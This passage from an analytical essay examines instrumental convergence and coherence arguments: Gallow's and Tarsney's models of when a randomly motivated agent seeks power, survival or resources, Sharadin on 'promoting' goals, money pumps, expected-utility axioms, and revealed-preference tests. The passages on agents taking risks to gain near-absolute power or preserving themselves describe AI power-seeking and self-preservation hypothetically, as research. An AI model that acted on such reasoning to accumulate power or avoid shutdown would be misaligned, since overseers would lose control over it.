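A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, the agent has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with a round of roulette. An agent that was equally likely to adopt any of the plans would play the first round with a probability of 91%. An agent that played all ten rounds would have only a 16% chance of surviving. The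 91% is probably too high, because an agent with random desires is slightly biased against plans that leave more to chance, as the roulette plans do.

### Acts that make later acts more effective

None of these examples includes anything much like acquiring resources or technology, which would make an agent's later actions more effective. Critics can also object that the even-odds result compares one complete plan with another, but a forecaster wants to know how many of the best plans begin by acquiring resources.

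An agent's first move can be predictable even when its preference between two complete plans is not. Suppose an agent has ten turns to set a dial, and on each turn it can move the dial by up to one notch in either direction. It can instead spend its first turn fitting a motor, which lets it move the dial by up to ten notches on each of the other nine. It can reach 21 positions without the motor and 181 with it. Suppose the agent cares only about the dial's final position, and the forecaster draws the utility of each position independently from the same distribution. In 160 cases out of 181, the agent can't reach its favourite position without the motor, so it fits the motor at least 88% of the time. Yet it is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans that end in different positions.

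The motor can count as an example of the bias Gallow describes towards having more choices, but in this case the bias favours technology. Gallow's doubts about technology and resources therefore depend on which choices an agent is likely to face. The paper does not assign probabilities to these choices, because Gallow knows of no natural way to do so.

The assumption that the agent's desires for different worlds are independent also matters. If a cruder motor could move the dial only in jumps of exactly ten notches, the agent could reach 19 positions with the motor and 21 without it, so an agent with independent desires would install it slightly less than half the time. But if an agent likes neighbouring positions about equally, even the crude motor is useful, because it can bring the dial close to almost any position the agent might want. People usually expect similar outcomes to have similar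 value, as with the sheep-counting states in Thorstad's Dreamland.

### Four definitions of power

Tarsney considers the situations that an agent can put itself in. A lottery assigns probabilities to final outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney's forecaster assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes does not change how likely a utility function is, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. The utilities need not be independent.

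Under these assumptions, instrumental convergence has three grades. If a goal is weakly convergent, a random agent choosing between two situations is at least as likely to pick the one that serves the goal better as the other. If the goal is strictly convergent, the agent is more likely to pick it, and if the goal is absolutely convergent, the agent picks it with probability 1. Absolute convergence gives a forecaster the full bit of information available in a choice between two options. Strict convergence guarantees some information, but possibly very little. For example, if the probability is 51%, the forecaster gains only 0.0003 bits.

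| When situation X gives more power than situation Y | Strongest grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Every lottery that Y offers lies strictly inside the range that X offers | Absolute |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers once we relabel the outcomes, and others besides | Weak |
| Once we relabel the outcomes, every lottery that Y offers lies strictly inside the range that X offers | Strict |

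In the proof for the first definition, an agent in X can do anything it could have done in Y, so it never does worse there. For any lottery that only X offers, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in Y. Small changes to that utility function don't alter the ranking, so a region of utility functions with positive probability favours X. Agents that find X and Y equally good choose at random, so overall more than half of agents choose X.

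Under the second definition, the agent's favourite lottery in Y lies strictly inside the range that X offers. An agent in X can therefore improve on that lottery by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will thus choose X, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Neither proof relies on swapping utilities between outcomes, so both still work if similar outcomes tend to have similar value.

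Relabelling lets us compare situations that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the forecast. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. If the agent goes up, the outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the two lower ones, so going down gives more power by the third definition. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first, so the two choices are equally likely.

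Tarsney connects the first two definitions to some of the means on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it more power. An agent can always ignore free information, so such information never narrows its options. Money, energy and computing power might add to an agent's options without removing any, though Tarsney says supposing so takes quite a bit of idealisation. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases neither definition ranks the options.

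Gallow considers a related definition of power, as an ability to achieve one's ends without incurring costs, and finds it uninteresting. Power in that sense is obviously useful, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing. Tarsney accepts that the first two proofs are elementary but replies that they still imply that some agents will give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position.

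### Why no ranking by power is complete

Tarsney proves that no single score can rank every situation by power in a way that predicts which one a random agent would probably choose. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence, shown here with four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

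| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one outcome out | Expected utility if it raises one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome would rather rule it out, while an agent that likes only one would rather make it more probable. A forecaster who is almost sure that the agent dislikes only one outcome, but has no idea which, favours no outcome over another and should be almost sure that the agent will choose to rule one out. A forecaster equally sure that the agent likes only one outcome should expect it to make one more probable instead. Both forecasters meet Tarsney's conditions as long as they leave a little probability for every other kind of utility function. A score that ranks one situation above the other will therefore mislead one of the forecasters,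 whichever it ranks higher.

Tarsney considers a score that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent could give to that set. With four outcomes, the two situations tie at about 0.65. The score therefore implies even odds between them, even though either forecaster could predict the choice with near certainty. These forecasters know only how many outcomes the agent would be happy with, which is much less than knowing its final goal.

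### Near-absolute power and rivals

The comparison is simpler if an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An easily pleased agent could use this power to avoid the one outcome it dislikes, and a demanding agent could use it to secure the one it likes. Neither could be in a better situation. Probably no real agent could ever have absolute power, but small changes in the available lotteries change their expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

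How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose an agent values four outcomes at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If it has no influence and all four are equally likely, its expected utility is 1/2. It would gamble on gaining absolute power as long as the chance of getting the worst outcome instead was below 50%. If it already expected a utility of 0.95, it would only accept a risk below 5%.

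Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, much like the present human world. There, even the strongest agent cannot hope to get close to absolute power. Trying to gain more power is usually dangerous and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Most choices then involve trade-offs that the definitions of power don't rank, so instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do. A forecaster who learned nothing more about the agent's goals would still need to know about its abilities and its rivals.

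An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone else suggests. Each friend then has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and will not give way, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power will also try to disempower others. A forecast can also matter without being informative. If the first superintelligent agent had a 50% chance of seeking power, we could predict whether it would do so no better than by tossing a coin, but Tarsney thinks that chance would be more than enough to worry about.

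### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument also relies on the idea that acquiring a great many resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this depends on what "promote" means. Naturally understood, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves open what that likelihood should be compared with.

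Sharadin favours judging whether an act promotes a goal by comparing it with a specific alternative. Suppose a job applicant will certainly get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, but would be turned down by the college president. Writing to the head rather than to the president promotes getting the job, but writing to the head rather than to the dean does not. Other comparisons give wrong answers in some cases. If we compare an act with not performing it, and the applicant would otherwise write to the dean, then writing to the head doesn't promote getting the job, although it guarantees it. If we compare every act with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even when any further contact would lead to rejection and doing nothing is the best thing the applicant can do.

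This changes what Bostrom's argument can establish. Sharadin imagines a man called Brett who would serve almost any goal of his better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This is no reason to fear Brett, because he will hardly ever have to choose between the two. Similarly, extreme resources serve almost any goal better than no resources, but few agents will face only those two options. It would be alarming if extreme resources served almost any goal better than moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks they don't. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

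The gum example works because success is practically certain either way. If a little doubt remained, an agent that cared about nothing else might keep spending resources to reduce it, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. More resources would also always help with open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin replies that Bostrom has not shown that most possible goals are open-ended. Even when a goal is open-ended, having more resources is different from trying to get them. Trying to acquire extreme resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones, and it can fail in worse ways.

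Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain it counts promotes the goal, but acquiring resources doesn't, because it doesn't change the count. This makes the account a poor guide to behaviour, since a sensible agent might well build a counting machine first. Supporters usually combine the account with one based on probability, which again requires specifying an alternative. A forecaster therefore has to know what else the agent could do, information that Gallow's and Tarsney's models both require from the start.

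### Preferences about actions

An agent may also care about what it does, apart from the results. Gallow allows for this by including the agent's acts in the description of each world. An agent that loves calculating pi, for example, might not want to take time off to acquire more computers. Tarsney's main results leave out such preferences, but the paper also considers an agent with an aversion to seeking power. No goal would then be absolutely convergent, because a strong enough aversion could outweigh any advantage. But a forecaster who knew nothing about the agent's preferences would have no reason to think an aversion more likely than an attraction, so the agent might still be more likely than not to choose power.

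How much more likely the agent is to seek power would depend on how strong these preferences are. Suppose the consequences of gaining power are worth a fixed amount to an agent, and its feelings about the act of seeking power add or subtract an amount drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the standard deviation is half the value of the consequences, the agent seeks power about 98% of the time and the forecast gains 0.84 bits. If it is ten times that value, the agent does so 54% of the time and the gain falls to 0.005 bits.

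The assumption that aversion and attraction to power are equally likely is hard to defend for a trained system. Tarsney accepts that real AI agents may predictably have values that disincline them to seek power, and developers have more reason to train in an aversion than an attraction. If such aversions were common and strong enough, most agents would turn down power even when it would help them achieve their other goals.

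## Arguments that capable agents must choose consistently

Gallow and Tarsney assume that an agent maximises expected utility, but a forecaster needs some reason to believe this about a mind nobody has met. Coherence arguments try to supply one. They start from the observation that inconsistent choices waste things the agent values, and conclude that a capable agent will choose consistently, whatever it wants. The usual version has two premises and a conclusion:

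- Unless an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off by its own preferences than an available alternative would.
- Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
- Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

A system could fit this "as if" description without calculating any utilities. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales traces the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and asks whether knowing that an AI system maximises expected utility would help anyone predict what it will do.

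### Losing money in a circle

Suppose a customer prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and would pay a cent each time to get the topping they prefer. The customer has a slice of mushroom pizza, and a seller offers to swap it for pineapple for one cent. The customer agrees, then pays another cent to swap pineapple for onion, and a third to swap onion for mushroom. The customer now has the same kind of slice as before and three cents less. By the customer's own standards, keeping the original slice would have been better, and the seller can repeat the same three offers.

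Yudkowsky uses a similar example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He notes that the loss doesn't require a cunning seller, because the cent can stand for wasted time, like the time Omohundro's traveller wastes driving in circles.

The money pump gives the customer a reason to give up at least one of the three preferences, but not any particular one. If the customer is never indifferent, there are eight possible patterns of preference among three toppings, and two of them are circular. A forecaster who rules out those two and treats the other six as equally likely gains about 0.4 of a possible 3 bits, but still has only even odds of predicting whether the customer will choose onion over pineapple. Consistency helps when the forecaster has seen some choices. For example, a customer who has chosen onion over pineapple and pineapple over mushroom should also choose onion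 over mushroom.

This kind of inference becomes more useful as the menu grows. Ten toppings make 45 pairs, and knowing that the customer ranks the toppings consistently provides about 23 of the 45 bits needed to predict every choice.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online introduction to the subject, suggests that the pizza example might generalise into a theorem that any agent without a consistent preference ordering must be following dominated strategies. The best-known theorem about expected utility, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proves something different. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, and modern versions use four conditions, or axioms.

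| Axiom | What it requires | An agent that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Cannot rank a wedding album against a jewelled egg, even when someone adds a dollar to the egg |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | Has circular tastes in pizza toppings |
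| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when Z is likely enough | Will accept no risk of death, however small, for a better pizza |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical | Prefers X to Y, but prefers a 50% chance of Y to a 50% chance of X |

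By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Doubling every utility or adding a million to each would not change its choices. The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences among lotteries and that the probabilities are given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both the probabilities and the utilities from an agent's preferences.

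Neither theorem mentions dominated strategies. Supporters of the coherence argument therefore need to show, for each axiom, that an agent that violates it can lose something and gain nothing in return. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses arguments of this kind to show that such violations are irrational. A forecaster, however, needs to know whether AI systems will in fact satisfy the axioms.

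Yudkowsky's argument for independence uses a pattern of choices called the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Yet many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, although these are the same two options with each chance of winning halved. Suppose someone with both preferences faces a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, they get nothing. If it lands tails, they get whichever option a switch is set to, initially the certain million. Before the toss, they pay a cent to set the switch to the 90% gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another cent to set it back, so they have spent two cents to end up with the option they started with.

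Someone who thinks ahead can avoid this loss. Like Gallow's sophisticated agent, they might foresee that they would switch back and refuse to pay the first cent, although this means giving up a gamble they currently prefer. Or, like the resolute agent, they might pay once and then leave the switch where it is. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues more generally that agents can violate independence without being exploitable.

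Bales finds no money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a cent to avoid a 1% risk of some terrible outcome, a cent to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. The agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales thinks a capable AI system might well behave like this. For example, a system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. One solution is to assume continuity for simplicity, and another is to use a formal model without it. Bales warns that a model with fewer axioms may also be less informative about what an agent will do.

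Yudkowsky concedes that his examples are not proofs and cites the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. The theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent must have such preferences.

Conversely, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) proves that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between an option and another that is better in every possible case. For example, suppose one ticket is drawn from infinitely many numbered tickets, each with probability zero, and a prize scheme pays 1/n units of utility if ticket n is drawn. The scheme beats getting nothing, whichever ticket comes up. But the first thousand tickets together have probability zero, and every later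 ticket pays at most 1/1,001, so the scheme's expected utility is at most 1/1,001. The same reasoning works for any number of tickets, so the expected utility must be zero, the same as getting nothing. The problem disappears if the probabilities of infinitely many separate events have to add up in the usual way, and it may not matter for any physical system.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

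The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley mainly disputes that agents must satisfy completeness, an axiom that rules out what he calls preferential gaps. An agent that is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer either pile if a dollar is added to it. An agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. Both agents may choose arbitrarily if they have to choose, so making a choice doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete.

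A trader might try to exploit an agent with a gap in its preferences. Suppose the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of these. It starts with the egg and the dollar. The trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent might accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. If the agent accepts again, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

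Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After it gives up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This is consistent with its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. But no utility function represents these preferences, because the album would need to have the same utility as both the egg with the dollar and the egg without it.

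Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so if Thornley is right, they may not work against an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Thornley also suggests that training AI systems to have incomplete preferences might help people keep the ability to shut them down.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent with no preference between two things will not object to swapping them, so a trader can lead it through whichever swaps complete the money pump. But Thornley's agent refuses any swap that would leave it with something worse than it gave up earlier. The AI researcher Rohin Shah sees the missing assumption as a minor oversight, since the complete class theorem still applies to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley answers that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to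 establish.

A stronger reply is that following the rule gradually fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent acts as though the album were worth more than the egg alone. An observer could roughly describe it as picking a utility function at random and then sticking to it. Some critics add that if chance decides which trades come up, the agent must settle its preferences in advance or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley answers that an agent with complete preferences can also, through bad luck, end up worse off than if it had chosen differently. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI system's behaviour, but does not argue this in detail.

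Knowing what an agent has already turned down can greatly improve a forecast. A forecaster who knows only that Thornley's agent is choosing between the album and the egg can do no better than even odds. One who also knows that the agent earlier turned down the egg and the dollar together can be certain that it will refuse the egg alone, and so gains a full bit of information about that choice.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

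Even if every inconsistency could leave an agent worse off, an advanced AI system might still have some. The argument for expecting none is that developers will work hard to make AI systems more capable, capable systems will displace weaker ones, and AI systems will help to build their successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove them. Bales thinks they would make systems less exploitable, but doubts that they would remove every weakness.

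Some successful institutions have circular preferences, which is a reason to doubt that capable agents must choose consistently. Suppose a company board has three members who are ranking three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, so either such cycles do them little harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Democracies can cycle in a similar way as one government replaces another.

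Greater intelligence also does not clearly make agents more consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions, which gives its preferences more ways to conflict.

Being immune to money pumps may also protect an agent less than it seems to. To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know about the agent's inconsistency, want to take advantage of it and control the goods in question. Bostrom noted that an agent may never meet such an exploiter. An exploiter can also use fraud, threats or a better understanding of the stock market, which all work even against agents with perfectly consistent preferences.

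Consistency also has drawbacks. Removing every inconsistency takes effort that developers could use to improve, say, the system's financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly also takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent describes the world in enough detail. And an AI system with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a system that instead prefers A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, and its creator, which prefers C to A, would see this as paying for something worse.

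Bales concludes that AI systems will probably be pushed towards behaving roughly like agents that can't be exploited, particularly in situations that they often encounter and where exploitation is a serious risk. A forecaster could therefore expect an AI system that trades with people every day to have few inconsistencies that those people could profit from. The same system might be much less consistent in choices it rarely faces.

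### Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah argues that an agent that perfectly maximises expected utility could behave in any way. One example is a robot that constantly twitches. If, given the complete history of the world up to each moment, a utility function assigns 1 to the twitch the robot makes next and 0 to every other action, the robot always gets the highest possible utility. The same construction works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A.

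Someone who looks like the victim of a money pump may also be getting what they want. In an example from Bales, a person pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to swap the carrot for an apple. Perhaps they wanted a banana at first, then a carrot, then an apple. Similarly, an airline isn't exploiting a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home.

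Any sequence of actions maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of the world. Knowing only that an agent maximises such a function therefore doesn't help a forecaster do better than assigning equal odds to every action, unless some utility functions are more likely than others. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but points out that this is a fact about AI developers and doesn't follow from the theorem. A system with an explicit utility function would be different, because the function would have to be fairly simple, and simple utility functions seem especially likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour.

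The claim that an agent maximises expected utility becomes informative once we limit what its utility can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent in a world without chance that cares only about the state it ends up in. Suppose there are three states and the agent can reach any of them from any other in one move. An agent that always stays where it is will finish in whichever state it started in, and this can be the best policy only if it values all three states equally.

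With one move left, the agent has 27 possible policies, because it can go to any of three states from each of three starting points. If it likes no two final states equally, only three policies can be optimal, and each leads to the same state from everywhere. A forecaster who doesn't know which state the agent prefers still gains about 3.2 of a possible 4.8 bits. As with the pizza customer, consistency doesn't help predict the agent's first choice, but here one choice is enough to predict all the others. If the agent could also care about the moves themselves, each of the 27 policies would be optimal for some utility function, and the forecaster would gain nothing.

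| What utility can depend on | What maximising it rules out | When the twitching robot maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history, including the agent's actions | Nothing | When it values exactly those twitches |
| Only the final state | Policies that make sense only if every final state is equally good | When no other behaviour would lead to a final state it likes better |
| Only the amount of money the agent ends up with | Any policy that earns less than another would | When it could not have earned more by doing something else |

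Wentworth and Lorell's theorem involves no trades or adversaries. This partly answers Bales's point that money pumps will be rare, since an agent that cares about a distant result can fall short of it even when no one exploits the agent. Bales accepts that events alone can lead an agent into a bad series of choices, but thinks this would justify only a limited immunity.

A stricter limit on what the agent is assumed to care about makes the claim more informative, but the forecaster must also know more about the agent's goal. Someone who knows that an agent cares only about money hardly needs a coherence argument. Wentworth and Lorell's weaker assumption, that the agent cares only about how things turn out, leaves open which outcome it wants. They argue that this assumption suits agents that carry out long-term plans, because such agents must be trying to influence things far from their immediate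 actions. Yudkowsky argues that training usually grades a system on results, and so penalises strategies that lead back to where they started.

Bales suggests looking at how developers train current systems, or assuming that capable systems will have fairly simple utility functions. If those functions were as open-ended as that of Omohundro's chess machine, the systems would probably pursue survival and resources. But both suggestions rely on evidence about how AI systems get their goals, which the axioms don't provide.

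### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's argument shows only what is logically possible. A forecaster also wants to know what is likely. A twitching robot could value exactly the twitches it makes, but few processes would produce such a robot.

Grace also distinguishes between looking consistent and being consistent. Two parked cars might each have a couple inside, one happy to sit and talk and the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. From outside, both cars are just parked, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off. Similarly, an AI system whose preferences conflict may have a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done.

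In another of Grace's examples, an AI assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership that seems worse than the $5 one. The assistant may just like agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims differently in each decision, it is wasting money it cares about.

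An agent that removes such conflicts will probably end up with preferences close to its original ones. For example, Grace suggests that an agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will also waste less effort and so pursue its aims more effectively, much as a car gets further if two drivers with different destinations stop taking turns at the wheel. Grace therefore expects agents to become more goal-directed as they become more consistent. These are hypotheses, and Grace acknowledges that it is not obvious what counts as a preference inside a system, as distinct from its behaviour.

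Pressure towards consistency could act in three ways. An agent might reform its own preferences, its makers or its training might make it more consistent, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must detect the inconsistency, be likely to lose enough to matter, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its preferences. The third condition can fail because each trade in a money pump looks like an improvement to the agent, so it might conclude that the trades were worth the money.

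The size of the loss depends on how often the agent makes the mistake. A pizza customer who goes round the circle once a year loses three cents a year and may never notice. An automated trading system that did this a thousand times a second would lose $30 a second, and its owners would soon repair it or turn it off. The pressure to become consistent also depends on how hard the inconsistency is to repair. People still make the choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, so the pressure on them cannot have been overwhelming. Grace cautions that AI systems may differ, since computers have quickly acquired some abilities that took humans much longer.

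Grace doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is, and a forecast depends heavily on its strength. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise give even odds that a future system will be goal-directed. If the pressure justified raising this to 60%, the forecaster would gain only 0.03 bits of information, but at 95% the gain would be 0.71 bits. A system with no preferences that its choices could frustrate would have no internal conflict to resolve. Shah's robot may be such a system, though its makers might still change it because they wanted it to do something other than twitch.

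## Tests of consistent choice in people and language models

Most arguments for consistency concern agents that nobody has built yet. But economists have long tested how consistent people's choices are, and researchers now run similar tests on language models. The economists' method, revealed preference, infers what people prefer from what they choose instead of asking them. An economist can test a shopper's consistency without knowing what the shopper likes, because the test checks only whether a single utility function could explain all the shopper's purchases.

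### Afriat's theorem

When a shopper buys one basket of goods and could have afforded another, economists call the first basket "directly revealed preferred" to the second. Preferences can also be inferred from a chain of choices. If the shopper chose A over an affordable B, and on another day chose B over an affordable C, then A counts as revealed preferred to C. In that case, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that the shopper never buys C on a day when A would have cost less.

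*Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) sets out the central result, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. A finite record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits it, meaning each basket bought had the highest utility of all those the shopper could afford at the time. The function has to be "non-satiated", meaning some small change to any basket would raise its utility. Without this condition every record would pass, because a function that gives all baskets the same utility fits any purchase. The function also depends only on what is in the basket, unlike the one that fits Shah's twitching robot.

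To check a record, a computer can look for two numbers for each purchase: *U*, the utility of the basket, and *λ*, the value of a little extra money at the time, which must be positive. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, the numbers must satisfy

*U*ₜ − *U*ₛ ≤ *λ*ₛ × (cost of basket *t* at the prices of *s* − cost of basket *s* at the prices of *s*).

If basket *t* would have been cheaper than the basket the shopper bought, the right-hand side is negative, so *t* must have the lower utility. When such numbers exist, at least one utility function fits the record, and usually many do.

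### Two shopping trips

Suppose a shopper has 3 coins to spend on rice and beans each week. In the first week, rice costs 2 coins a kilogram and beans cost 1. In the second week, the prices are swapped. The shopper buys 1.4 kg of rice and 0.2 kg of beans in the first week, then 0.2 kg of rice and 1.4 kg of beans in the second.

Each of these baskets would have cost only 1.8 coins in the other week, so the shopper passed over each one when it would have left 1.2 coins to spare. Afriat's inequalities would then require each basket to have a lower utility than the other. A trader could exploit this, much as in the money pumps described earlier, by buying each basket in the week when it costs 1.8 coins and selling it to the shopper for 3 in the other week. The trader would make a profit of 2.4 coins from the 6 the shopper spends.

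Even a shopper who chooses at random will usually avoid this kind of mistake. In the first week the shopper can buy at most 1.5 kg of rice, and could also afford the same basket in the second week only if it contains at least 1 kg of rice. Those baskets make up a third of the first budget line. Similarly, the shopper could afford a basket from the second line in the first week only if it contains at least 1 kg of beans, which is true of a third of that line. A violation requires both choices to fall in these thirds, so that the shopper buys a lot of each food in the week when it is expensive. A shopper who picks a point on each line uniformly at random does this with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and so passes the test 8 times in 9.

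Many shoppers with very different preferences would pass. For example, someone who values *r* kilograms of rice and *b* kilograms of beans at the smaller of 2*r* + *b* and *r* + 2*b* would be equally happy with any choice outside those two thirds. Someone who cares only about rice and someone who hates it would both pass too.

A forecaster who knows only that the shopper is consistent can rule out a ninth of the possible pairs of choices. Spreading the probability evenly over the rest gains log₂(9/8), or about 0.17 bits, for the two choices together. Seeing the first week's purchase helps only if the shopper bought more than 1 kg of rice. The second basket must then contain less than 1 kg of beans, and the forecaster gains 0.58 bits. If the shopper bought less rice than that, consistency doesn't limit the second choice.

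The test also depends on how prices change. If the shopper's income had risen from 3 coins to 4 while prices stayed the same, the two budget lines would never cross, and no pair of choices could fail the test.

### How demanding a test is

A high pass rate therefore means little unless we know how easily a shopper could have failed. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real shoppers with imaginary ones who choose at random along the same budget lines. His measure of a test's power is the share of these random shoppers who fail it, which is 1/9 in the rice and beans example.

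The economist and game theorist Reinhard Selten suggested scoring a theory by taking the share of real people who behave as it predicts and subtracting the share of possible behaviour that it allows. The score runs from −1 to 1. If every real shopper passed the test with rice and beans, its score would be 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. A theory that allows all possible behaviour scores 0, even though everyone passes.

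Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, recommended Selten's measure for studies of household spending. They worried that economists who find that households satisfy GARP can't tell whether the theory has succeeded or whether almost any pattern of spending would have passed. They applied the measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change an economist's view of how well the theory performs.

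*Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) shows how large the change can be. Demuynck used records of what 671 Spanish households spent on 14 kinds of goods over eight quarters, and simulated 1,000 random shoppers for each household. The sample included only households that bought tobacco every quarter, because Demuynck also wanted to test theories of habit. The shares in the table follow from the scores Demuynck reports.

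| Theory | Households that pass | Random behaviour that passes | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP: the household maximises the same utility function each quarter | 92% | 91% | 1.2 |
| The household plans ahead, and last quarter's smoking affects its utility | 26% | 23% | 3.3 |
| The household plans ahead, and smoking builds up an addiction that slowly wears off | 53% | 38% | 15.1 |
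| The household plans ahead, and past consumption doesn't matter | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1 |

Households passed GARP 92% of the time, but random shoppers would have passed almost as often, and the difference could be due to chance. A forecaster who used these figures to predict whether a household would pass would gain about 0.001 bits over one who assumed random shopping. By contrast, only one household in 671 satisfied the strictest theory.

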